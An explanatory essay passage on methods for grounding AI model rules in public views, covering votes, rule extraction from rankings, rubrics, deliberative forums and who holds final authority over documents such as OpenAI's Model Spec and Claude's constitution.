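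Safety came first for 32.6 percent of people, honesty for 22.6, autonomy for 19.2, helpfulness for 18.1 and equity for 7.6. This is compatible with the broad agreement on Polis, because the public constitution contains principles in favor of all five values, and people can approve of every one while disagreeing about which should take priority.

The disagreement is milder than these percentages suggest. The researchers assigned each person's five values weights that add up to 1, and for people who put safety first, its weight was on average only 0.08 higher than that of their second value. Participants saw every scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time, and changed their answer about a fifth of the time. Each pair of values also had only one scenario, so the ranking depends on how the researchers wrote that scenario. For example, someone who wants the AI to write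 the resignation letter at once might want more caution when a user asks about a lethal dose.

A developer could sensibly use approval votes first to find candidate rules, then ask people about tradeoffs where the popular rules conflict. For the chatbot that answers questions about doses, elections and jokes, nearly everyone might approve of both "be helpful" and "be politically neutral". The developer would still have to ask them whether the chatbot should compare two candidates' tax plans if some readers will see the comparison as biased.

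### Short rules and long documents

People may know what they want and still write poor rules. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. An AI given these instructions predicted 71 percent of their later choices, while an AI that saw only their 13 earlier choices predicted 74 percent. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices, so words could convey the preferences, but the participants struggled to find the right words. They also couldn't reliably tell which method worked better for them.

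Lotteries are private, while a chatbot's rules apply to everybody, so the gap could be larger or smaller for chatbot rules. Still, the result supports letting people state their concerns in their own words and having someone else draft the rules, as long as the people who raised the concerns then check the draft.

The wording of a principle also affects how often applying it leads to the response people chose. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a small language model apply 185 principles to conversations in which people had already chosen a response. The model's choices matched people's 57.8 percent of the time on average. The odds of a match were 27 percent higher for principles that described what a response should do than for those that described what it should avoid, a difference of about six percentage points.

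They also found that a model trained on 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles did about as well on tests of safety and general ability as one trained on all 58. Lists of 15 rules are much easier for people to read and compare. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model just one principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved quite well, but specific principles gave the researchers more control over particular behaviors. Such a broad principle would also tell voters little about what they were approving, and people who want different things can agree on vague wording.

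Developers have moved toward longer documents. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's constitution from fewer than 350 words in 2022, through a list of short rules in 2023, to a long document in 2026 that gives reasons for its values and ranks them. The reasons should help readers work out how a rule applies to a new case. But the parts depend on each other, so people can't easily vote on one sentence at a time.

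Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution mainly for Claude and describes it as "optimised for precision over accessibility". Shany contrasts this with OpenAI's Model Spec, which is primarily for human readers (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Most people would probably drop out if they had to read either document in full before voting. Nearly half of the people who began the heart transplant study gave up, even though it asked only for a series of short comparisons.

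Developers could instead show people two versions of one provision, with the reasons for each and a summary of the rest of the document. People's choices would settle that provision without showing that they accept the document as a whole. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, AI constitutions don't come from a democratic process that signals people's consent.

Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording disagreement in the document itself. A committee of developers and citizens would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's version alongside the majority's if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and divides groups rather than a few individuals. The organizers of the Polis experiment could then have kept the statements about the common good and individual liberty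 instead of dropping both.

So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tried the procedure only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and even when every simulated citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds.

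## Inferring rules from judgments of responses

Developers can also base rules on public views without asking the public to read or write any rules. Instead of reading a document as long as OpenAI's Model Spec, people judge responses to particular prompts, and analysts work out which rules would explain the judgments. However, someone other than the person judging then has to decide which rule that person's choice supports.

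OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the largest attempt so far to revise a model's rules this way. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. All could read English, and they could explain their choices in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants did not read the Model Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained the ranking and answered some further questions, which typically took 22 minutes in total.

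One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Response A listed environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and called the decision personal. Response B defended the freedom to eat beef, and Response C defended beef as part of many cultures' heritage. Response D argued that people should definitely stop, because cows are sentient. Participants ranked the responses once by their own preferences and once by what would be best for the world. Eight of the 14 people who judged this prompt gave the same ranking both times. For the second ranking, participants were asked to look beyond their own tastes, but they were still comparing four answers to one prompt.

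### Comparing people's rankings with the Model Spec

To check whether people's preferences fit the Spec, OpenAI built the *Model Spec Ranker*, a language model that ranks the same four responses by how well they follow the Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

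The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. The ranker had already learned from human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how it applied the Spec. It might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Spec. OpenAI doesn't report that comparison, but another experiment suggests it matters. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model pick the better of two responses without giving it any rules. Their results imply that it matched people's majority choice roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time.

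Some of the choices were also easy. On the beef prompt, 13 of the 14 people preferred A to D. A ranker can agree with people often by getting such pairs right, even if it misjudges the finer distinctions that a written rule is supposed to settle.

### From disagreements to changes in the Spec

OpenAI looked for two kinds of change to the Spec in the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed most. A clarification improves the wording when people want something the Spec's principles already support, while a change of principle is necessary when they want something the principles rule out.

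In what OpenAI calls the fully automated loop, a reasoning model read the rankings and written explanations and proposed new wording for the Spec. The ranker then ranked the responses again under the amended Spec, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In one version, the model read large batches of conversations to find broad patterns. In another, it read one conversation at a time to catch subtler problems. The two versions' proposals largely overlapped.

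In the human-first loop, a researcher read the judgments and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then assessed whether participants' explanations supported the idea behind each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher concluded from one conversation that participants would want the model to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated loop had missed this. But a researcher couldn't read all the answers if a hundred thousand people took part.

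OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals internally and decided what to adopt, weighing them against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that the data couldn't show. The table gives three of the outcomes, taken from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the study.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | The old wording did not state this explicitly. |
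| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | It could enable individualized political targeting on a large scale. |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this, but the safeguards needed more work. |

The refusal is defensible because a participant who approved of a tailored message was judging one message, and a campaign could use the same permission to write to millions of voters. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged responses in isolation, for example by assessing erotica without considering children's safety. But it could have described these risks to participants and asked them again. Instead, staff weighed the risks for them, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds.

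Participants also never saw the final proposals. OpenAI concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that finding out would require asking them about each change and its effects on the model. It also worries that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find those parts hard to interpret. The company was still investing in collective alignment in March 2026, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

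### Why several rules fit the same choice

The 13 people who preferred A to D on the beef prompt had different reasons. One liked that A gave the pros and cons, and another found D preachy. A third didn't want a chatbot to give orders. A fourth objected that C and D used "us" and "our", as if the AI were human. Each reason suggests a rule that explains the choice, but the rules can require different answers to a new prompt, such as one asking whether people should stop smoking.

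| Rule that explains choosing A over D | Answer it would favor on smoking |
|---|---|
| Give the arguments on both sides | List the pleasures of smoking alongside the risks |
| Leave personal choices to the user | Describe the risks and say that the decision is the user's |
| Don't present a contested opinion as fact | Say yes, because the harm is not in dispute |
| Don't write as if the AI were human | Any answer that avoids "us" and "our" |

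Analysts can separate two of these rules only by showing people responses that satisfy one rule but not the other. For example, a response could give only the arguments against beef but leave the decision to the user. If every balanced response in a study also leaves the decision to the user, no number of rankings will show whether people care about balance or about making the decision themselves.

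The same problem arises in the mathematics of preference learning. Suppose we describe each option by d numbers and assume that a person scores it by a weighted sum of them. If δ is the list of differences between the chosen option and the rejected one, the choice shows only that

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d > 0

A single choice between two options rules out only half of the possible directions for the weights. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model represents each option as 4,096 numbers, and each person makes 20 choices. Even if every choice revealed exactly how much better the chosen option was, we would have only 20 equations for 4,096 unknown weights. To learn anything, the analyst has to assume that some explanations are more plausible than others.

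### Extracting rules automatically

Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, reverses Constitutional AI, which uses rules to choose between responses. It starts with a large set of choices and uses a five-step algorithm to find a short list of rules that explains them. The list has at most n rules, selected so that a language model using them can reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

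1. A language model reads each pair of responses, along with people's choice, and proposes several rules that would explain it.
2. A clustering algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm picks one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and reports which response the rule favors, or that the rule is irrelevant.
5. The algorithm discards rules that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top n.

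For the beef prompt, the first step might produce all four rules in the table above. The fourth step can distinguish between them, because other pairs may contain a one-sided answer that people liked or a balanced one that they didn't. But the final ranking favors rules that apply widely over rarer ones that are more often right. The same count had this effect on descriptions of how two models differ.

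Findeis and colleagues tested whether the rules carry information by reversing people's choices, so that the worse response won. A language model given rules extracted from 324 reversed choices matched 61 percent of another 324 reversed choices, compared with 34 percent without rules. With the original choices, the extracted rules did no better than the model's own judgment. The method can therefore describe preferences that the model doesn't share, but a good fit to ordinary preferences doesn't show that the rules produced it.

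In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found that the first step often produced far too specific rules. One rule was to prefer the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the instructions to ask for more general rules and picked the most typical rule from each group instead of a random one. They also tried writing each rule from three similar pairs at once.

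The table shows how many choices in new data a language model could reproduce when given the best version's rules, and when given irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs.

| Data | Extracted rules | Irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a large difference in rated quality | 76% | 47% |
| Ordinary pairs about harmlessness | 61% | 57% |

The extracted rules outperformed irrelevant ones by only about four points on the ordinary pairs. Henneking and Beger note that the responses in this dataset differ so subtly that even people struggle to tell which one was preferred. A developer who extracts rules from such data would learn little about what people want.

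Some rules fit the data even though hardly anyone would defend them. A rule to select the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 percent of choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and 58 percent in PRISM. Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators follow such rules consciously. Long answers may contain more of what people want. They also warn that several lists of rules may explain the same choices equally well. A developer who put the best-fitting rules into a model spec could, for example, instruct the model to be wordy when people chose long answers for their content.

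### Asking for criteria as well as rankings

One way to narrow down the explanations is to ask people what they were looking for. OpenAI did this in the same study and published the results in January 2026. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants ranked the responses to a prompt, then rated six criteria on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated these.

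After removing unusable entries, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The criteria for each prompt form a *rubric*, a list of what a response should do or avoid. The full version of the rubric keeps all the criteria, including contradictory ones. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the positively rated criteria included both leaving out religious commentary and adding relevant Islamic context. The core version usually keeps four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For this prompt it kept neither of these two, so someone reading only the core version wouldn't know that anyone had raised religion.

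The full version scores a response by adding up the criteria it meets. Each criterion counts for

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. Suppose 16 people give "presents both sides" an average of 6 and "takes one side" an average of −4, and one person adds "explains the history" with a rating of 9. These criteria are worth 12, −8 and 9 points, so the highest achievable score is 12 + 9 = 21. A response that presents both sides but leaves out the history scores 12/21, or 0.57. One that takes one side and explains the history scores 1/21, or 0.05. The fourth root gives a single person a lot of influence, since one person's 9 counts for three quarters as much as 16 people's average of 6. The core version's score is the share of its criteria that a response meets.

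Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. Participants ranked three responses to each prompt: the original favorite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The rubrics predicted the crowd's average ranking better, ordering about 75 percent of pairs correctly. The two figures are compatible because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals.

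But on the original four responses, the full rubrics ordered only 61 percent of pairs correctly and the core rubrics 58 percent, even though the people who wrote the criteria had just read those responses. This is puzzling because the original responses had a wider range of scores, and the researchers found that people's choices are easier to predict when scores are far apart. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the figures for the two sets directly. The new set included a response written to meet the criteria, which may have made its rankings easier to predict. Either way, the rubrics don't account for a substantial part of people's preferences.

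The main advantage of inferred rules over rankings is that people can inspect and dispute them. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria, while the chat version of GPT-5 missed two, including one that required encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote that norm can remove the criterion and check whether the models' order changes. The example also shows how hard it is to remove conflicts between rules, since the core rubric requires both a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions and a statement that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

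A collection of rubrics still isn't a policy, because each rubric covers a single prompt and an analyst has to decide how far its criteria extend. For example, the rubric for a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy includes a criterion against implying that poorer people are lazy. That criterion could support a rule about poverty, a rule about stereotypes, or a general rule against insulting people.

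### Returning the inferences to people

People could check what an analyst has inferred from their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between movies.

They first had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed the reasons into ten named dimensions. Those for dilemmas included privacy and respect for tradition, and those for movies included emotional depth and humor. The preference model then had to learn ten weights for each person instead of 4,096. It predicted unseen choices more accurately than a model that used ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. Assuming that people choose for reasons we can name therefore helps to identify their preferences.

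After each choice, some participants also saw three inferences about themselves, for example that they love emotional movies. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table shows how much these corrections added to the accuracy of the ten-dimension model.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
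| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The three gains are statistically significant, and the small loss for movies could easily be due to chance. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. People in all four groups preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, including the movie group, whose corrections hadn't improved the predictions. So people's approval of an inferred description is not enough to show that it is accurate.

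Wojtowicz and colleagues also extracted 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, clarity and depth, but didn't test them with people. These dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with about 15 percent for dilemmas and movies, so chatbot preferences may be harder to describe this way. Movie tastes are also personal, whereas a developer that has confirmed what each person wants from a chatbot still has to combine their wishes into rules for everyone.

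For the beef prompt, a developer could show a participant the inferred rule "leave personal choices to the user" next to the answer the rule would produce to a question about smoking. Someone who disliked only D's tone could then reject the rule before it reached the Spec, an opportunity OpenAI's participants did not have.

### Voting on rules or inferring them

Inferring rules has an advantage over public voting on principles because people can often recognize a bad response without being able to write the rule that would prevent it. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is consistent with this, since people's choices predicted their later decisions slightly better than their written instructions did. Judging responses also makes people consider specific wording, whereas a principle such as "an AI should be respectful" is so general that nearly everyone can agree with it.

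However, people can only react to the responses they see. OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants couldn't object to behavior that the prompts didn't elicit. Participants on Polis, by contrast, could add statements on any subject. Bell and colleagues found that annotators rarely mention fairness when explaining their choices, which suggests that this difference matters.

Some concerns may not show up in choices. Flanigan and Si's result about perfectly inseparable priorities applies to any method that relies on comparisons alone, however it extracts the rules. Written explanations can help, because a participant can write that the chatbot should treat both parties alike even if the ranking doesn't show it. Analysts should therefore treat the explanations as evidence, as well as using them to interpret the rankings.

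Voting also gives a clearer basis for claiming public support. If 85 percent of voters agree with a statement, a developer can report that they support it, at least in the abstract. A rule that fits 85 percent of people's choices is only consistent with those choices, and other rules might fit just as well, so the developer shouldn't call it publicly approved until people have seen it.

The two routes work best in sequence. A developer can use judgments of responses to find possible rules, show people new prompts where those rules would lead to different responses, and then ask them to vote on the rules that remain. Suppose most people dislike a response in which the chatbot praises one election candidate. They may want the chatbot to give no opinions on elections, or only to be equally frank about both candidates. Asking it which candidate's tax plan is better would distinguish these rules,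 because the chatbot would have to decline under the first but could answer under the second if it judged both plans by the same standard.

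## Letting people discuss rules and test them on cases

A vote records what people think of a rule when they first read it. In a *deliberation*, people receive information and hear each other's reasons before they decide, and they may change their minds or revise the rule. Someone who doesn't know that chatbots make up facts will struggle to judge a rule about medical advice, and someone who has never been mocked at work may not consider the target of a cruel joke until another participant brings it up. Few people can foresee everything a rule would require, so they need a chance to rewrite it after seeing what it does.

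### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

*Reflective equilibrium* is the philosopher John Rawls's term for the result of revising principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, a person can change whichever they are less sure of.

Suppose a panel is working on the rule "write no cruel jokes about real people" for a chatbot. The members agree that the chatbot should refuse to mock a colleague's weight. But the rule also forbids a cruel joke about a prime minister who broke a campaign promise, and nearly all of them think that people should be free to mock their leaders. They are surer of this than of the rule, so they change the rule to "write no cruel jokes about private individuals".

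In the second round, they try the new rule on two more requests. The first is for a joke about the prime minister's stammer. The rule allows it, but the members object, so they add that jokes about public figures may attack their public conduct but not a disability. The second is for a brutal birthday roast of a friend. The rule forbids this, and at first most members think the chatbot should write it anyway because the friend will laugh. Then somebody points out that a bully could send the same request about a classmate. The members decide their first judgment was wrong and keep the ban, but they add that the chatbot may offer affectionate teasing instead.

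The panel should then recheck the requests from the first round, because a change that fixes one case can make another worse. A different set of requests might also have led the same people to a different rule that satisfied them just as well. Reaching equilibrium shows that the members' views are consistent, but not that another panel would agree with them.

### Testing rules while writing them

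*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a website built for this kind of revision. Students in two university courses used it to write rules on the use of generative AI in their coursework. They voted on whether to allow particular uses, regardless of the current rules, and then revised the rules to fit the cases they agreed on. This helps a group find out whether its members disagree about which uses to allow or only about how to word the rule, since better wording can resolve only the second kind of disagreement.

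The students reached more consensus and gave their rules more support than students whose version didn't guide them to use cases. They also found it easier to understand each other's views. This is good evidence that cases help a group agree, though a group can agree on a bad rule.

A group writing rules for a chatbot can also give them to a model and see how it responds. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, first observed 19 workshops in early 2024 in which nine mental health experts drafted rules with OpenAI. The experts had no model that followed their drafts, so they couldn't check what effect the rules had. One worried that a rule that sounds good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

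Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared document in which a small group writes rules while each member privately tries them on a model. Whenever the group saves a new version of the rules, the model answers a set of test conversations again. Members can also rewrite a bad answer together, and an AI suggests a rule that would lead to the better one.

In the evaluation, 22 experts in mental health and law worked in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler tool, which let them edit and test rules but had no built-in test conversations or checklist for good rules. Of the rules they wrote with PolicyPad, 51.9 percent were new relative to published documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, compared with 18.2 percent with the simpler tool. One group of lawyers wanted the chatbot to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do"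 questions to a lawyer. Another wanted it to ask where the user lives before answering in full, because the law varies by location.

The new rules may not be better. Feng and colleagues had experts rate the rules of another group in their field and found no significant difference between the two tools. Their measure of novelty is also uncertain, because the two researchers who made the final decisions agreed only moderately before discussing them. The groups also may not have checked their drafts very closely. Members rarely challenged each other, and they accepted every rule the AI suggested, sometimes because an imperfect suggestion gave them ideas.

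### Deliberation with hundreds of people

A thousand people can't talk through every line of a draft the way three experts can. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used *collective dialogues*, in which participants read background material, answer open questions in writing, and vote on a sample of each other's answers. A statistical method then estimates how each person would have voted on the rest.

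They ran the process three times with Americans, to write rules for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each run involved 1,500 or 1,600 people, took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

1. In the first dialogue, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue and gave their views.
2. GPT-4 turned the answers with the broadest support into draft rules, and the organizers chose which to keep.
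3. Experts suggested changes to the draft.
4. Another 250 to 300 people commented on it, and the organizers revised it again.
5. A final 1,000 people voted on each rule and on the whole policy.

Konya and colleagues scored each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least, to find the answers with the broadest support. An answer that 90 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans agree with scores 55, so it ranks below one that 60 percent of each party agree with. The formula from the Polis experiment multiplies the two rates, which would reverse the ranking (0.495 against 0.36).

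In the final votes, 75 percent supported the medical policy, 78 percent the vaccine policy and 81 percent the policy on wars, with at least 70 percent support in every demographic group. These participants voted on a complete set of rules, which the Polis participants never had the chance to do. Support for the individual medical rules ranged from 63 to 81 percent, so at least 12 percent of voters must have backed the whole medical policy without supporting its least popular rule.

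People sometimes disagree about rules because they predict different effects. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants a chatbot to keep a user in a health crisis alive but doesn't know which answer would do that. The paper proposes letting the public set the objectives and having experts write rules to achieve them. The heart transplant study asked people about results instead of decisions for a similar reason.

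They tried this for three kinds of mental health request, from general questions to emergencies. About 600 Americans took part in two dialogues. The first produced draft objectives, which seven mental health experts revised. In the second, participants voted on the revised objectives. Between 96 and 98 percent supported each set, compared with 76 percent for an earlier mental health policy from a similar process. The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of request.

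Konya and colleagues suggest that separating objectives from predictions revealed hidden agreement. That is plausible, but objectives are also easier to agree on because, like the popular principles from Polis, they don't specify which should come first when they conflict. The researchers also kept only objectives with more than 75 percent support, and the public didn't vote on the rules.

The experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's rating is the share who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. The ratings averaged 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it is less certain that the rules serve the objectives than that the public supports the objectives. However, a good rule needn't serve every objective.

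A language model can then score a response by averaging how well the response follows each rule, weighted by the rule's rating. Fully following a rule counts as 1 and breaking it counts as −1, so a response that fully follows a rule rated 0.6 and breaks one rated 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. On 65 responses, these scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' direct ratings of how well the responses served the objectives.

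### Asking which value is wiser

Looking for common ground can reward vague statements that nobody minds. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead asked 500 Americans which of two values was wiser in a particular context. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from the parent of a boy who refuses to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons carried by the January 6 rioters.

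A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the answer should take into account. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then summarized their replies as a value that they could edit. One consideration collected this way was whether the chatbot could help the person find people with more wisdom and life experience.

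Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a context if people who learn to choose by the first no longer need the second. The first value may clarify what mattered about the second or balance it with other concerns. To collect these judgments, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant said whether the people in three stories had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 links.

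Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, C also gets credit for A's win over B. On the abortion question, the most common value among women who had considered an abortion was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of this ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. The evidence is weak because it covers only one value on one question.

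When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89 percent called its position fair. The stories are a greater concern. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants who said yes may have been responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. They could test this by showing other people stories in which the change goes the other way. If majorities approved of both directions, the link would mostly reflect the storytelling rather than the values.

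### How opinions changed in the Stanford forums

To find out how deliberation affects people's opinions, researchers need to ask the same questions before and after it. Konya and colleagues did this for a few questions in the 2023 dialogues and found that support for a policy rose every time after people had rated its rules one by one. They didn't compare these people with others who hadn't rated the rules.

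Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab measures changes in opinion more thoroughly, with a method called Deliberative Polling. A representative sample answers a survey and receives briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants then discuss the proposals in small video groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and take the survey again. Software moderates the discussions by managing the speaking order, encouraging quiet people to talk, and intervening when someone is uncivil.

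The lab has run several of these forums with Meta. The 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The next, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, had nearly 900 in five countries (the lab's 2025 report of the same title).

In November 2025, six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, joined a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the US and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action.

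In a separate Meta forum that month, 319 Americans answered questions about AI glasses that can record what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published detailed results. The remaining participants placed themselves in the middle.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always monitor the surroundings and decide when to record | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
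| Glasses choose what to record but ask permission first | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% | 15% → 4% |
| Glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use glasses there | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% | 7% → 2% |
| No rules for using glasses in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% | 8% → 0% |

On the first proposal, opposition rose by 18 points but support fell by only two, mostly because fewer people were in the middle or gave no answer. Deliberation seems to have led undecided people to form an opinion more than it converted supporters. On the last proposal, support fell by 12 points, so some people did stop supporting it. Average ratings changed significantly on 12 of the 27 proposals about when glasses should record and who should decide how people use them.

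### Who makes the final decision

The companies in these forums asked for opinions but kept the decisions for themselves. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect and lists what participants wanted, such as being told when they are dealing with an AI agent. Meta doesn't commit to following any of it. OpenAI's staff likewise decided which changes from the company's ranking study to adopt.

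Anthropic spent part of 2026 talking to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company hopes these conversations "might inform" what it writes in Claude's constitution, which values it trains Claude to have, and which behavior it tests. It plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

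In one conversation, scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can help people keep to their values under pressure. This led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that returns a reminder of its ethical commitments. With it, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, although the company doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. Outside advice influenced this research, but Anthropic describes no outside group with the power to approve or block a change to the constitution.

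Critics say such consultation adds little legitimacy if participants have no authority over the rules. A company that adopts only the suggestions it already liked will end up with the document it would have written anyway, but can claim to have consulted the public. Kuo and colleagues describe how communities may reject rules made without them, as when volunteer moderators on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went on strike over a policy on AI-generated content that the company had imposed without consulting the community. They also quote the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules should be able to take part in changing them. In their study, students wrote rules and then refined them with instructors, and the refined rules became official course policy.

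Advice can still improve a document when the company is free to ignore it. The experts who used PolicyPad, for instance, wrote rules that the published documents lacked. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish *input legitimacy*, which depends on whether the right people were heard and their views counted properly, from *output legitimacy*, which depends on how good the result is. Optional advice can add to output legitimacy, but it adds much less to input legitimacy.

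Another reply is that the participants have no mandate either. Nobody elected the few hundred people in a forum, and they don't have to answer for the harm if a rule turns out badly. A binding vote would also give a lot of power to whoever writes the briefing material and selects the proposals. This is a good reason not to let a panel write the whole document, but a weak reason to deny it any authority. For a disputed rule, such as the one on cruel jokes, a developer could let a panel choose between two or three versions that the developer considers safe. It could also promise in advance to adopt the panel's choice or publish its reasons for refusing. Outsiders could then see whether the consultation had made any difference, which is hard to tell when a developer says only that conversations might inform a document.

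### Better judgments or just different ones

People who change their minds after a forum may understand the question better, or the forum may have steered them. The knowledge test in the forum on AI glasses gives some evidence of better understanding. The share of participants who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51 to 79 percent, and for "hallucinations" (false statements that language models make up) it rose from 38 to 55 percent. But participants mainly learned terms. The share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12 to 13 percent, and the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40 to 47 percent. Knowing the terms may be enough to decide whether glasses should record without permission, but people who judge a chatbot's rules also have to anticipate how it will apply them.

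The briefing material could have influenced opinions too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025 in all ten national samples, by between 1 and 12 points. People may have learned about useful applications, but a forum organized with a company that sells AI products could also produce this result by presenting AI favorably. An advisory committee checked the material on glasses, which makes obvious bias unlikely, but an equally balanced briefing by other writers might have had a different effect. One in five participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

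A control group can help to rule out other causes of a change in opinion. People who didn't attend the forum on glasses also took both surveys, but the lab's report compares their opinions with the participants' only before the event. The two groups gave similar answers to all but two proposals, so the participants were probably not an unusual sample. Comparing the second surveys would show whether opinions also shifted among people who hadn't deliberated. The forum probably caused the largest changes, but the smaller ones are harder to attribute to it.

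Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 319 independent participants, the margin of error for a percentage near 50 is about 5.5 points. But people who talk to each other are not independent, because one persuasive speaker can sway a whole group. If each group had ten members and answers within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the 319 people would provide about as much information as 319 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 168 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 7.6 points. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the lab's 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI law included only 52 people from Colorado, which gives a margin of about 14 points even without allowing for group discussion.

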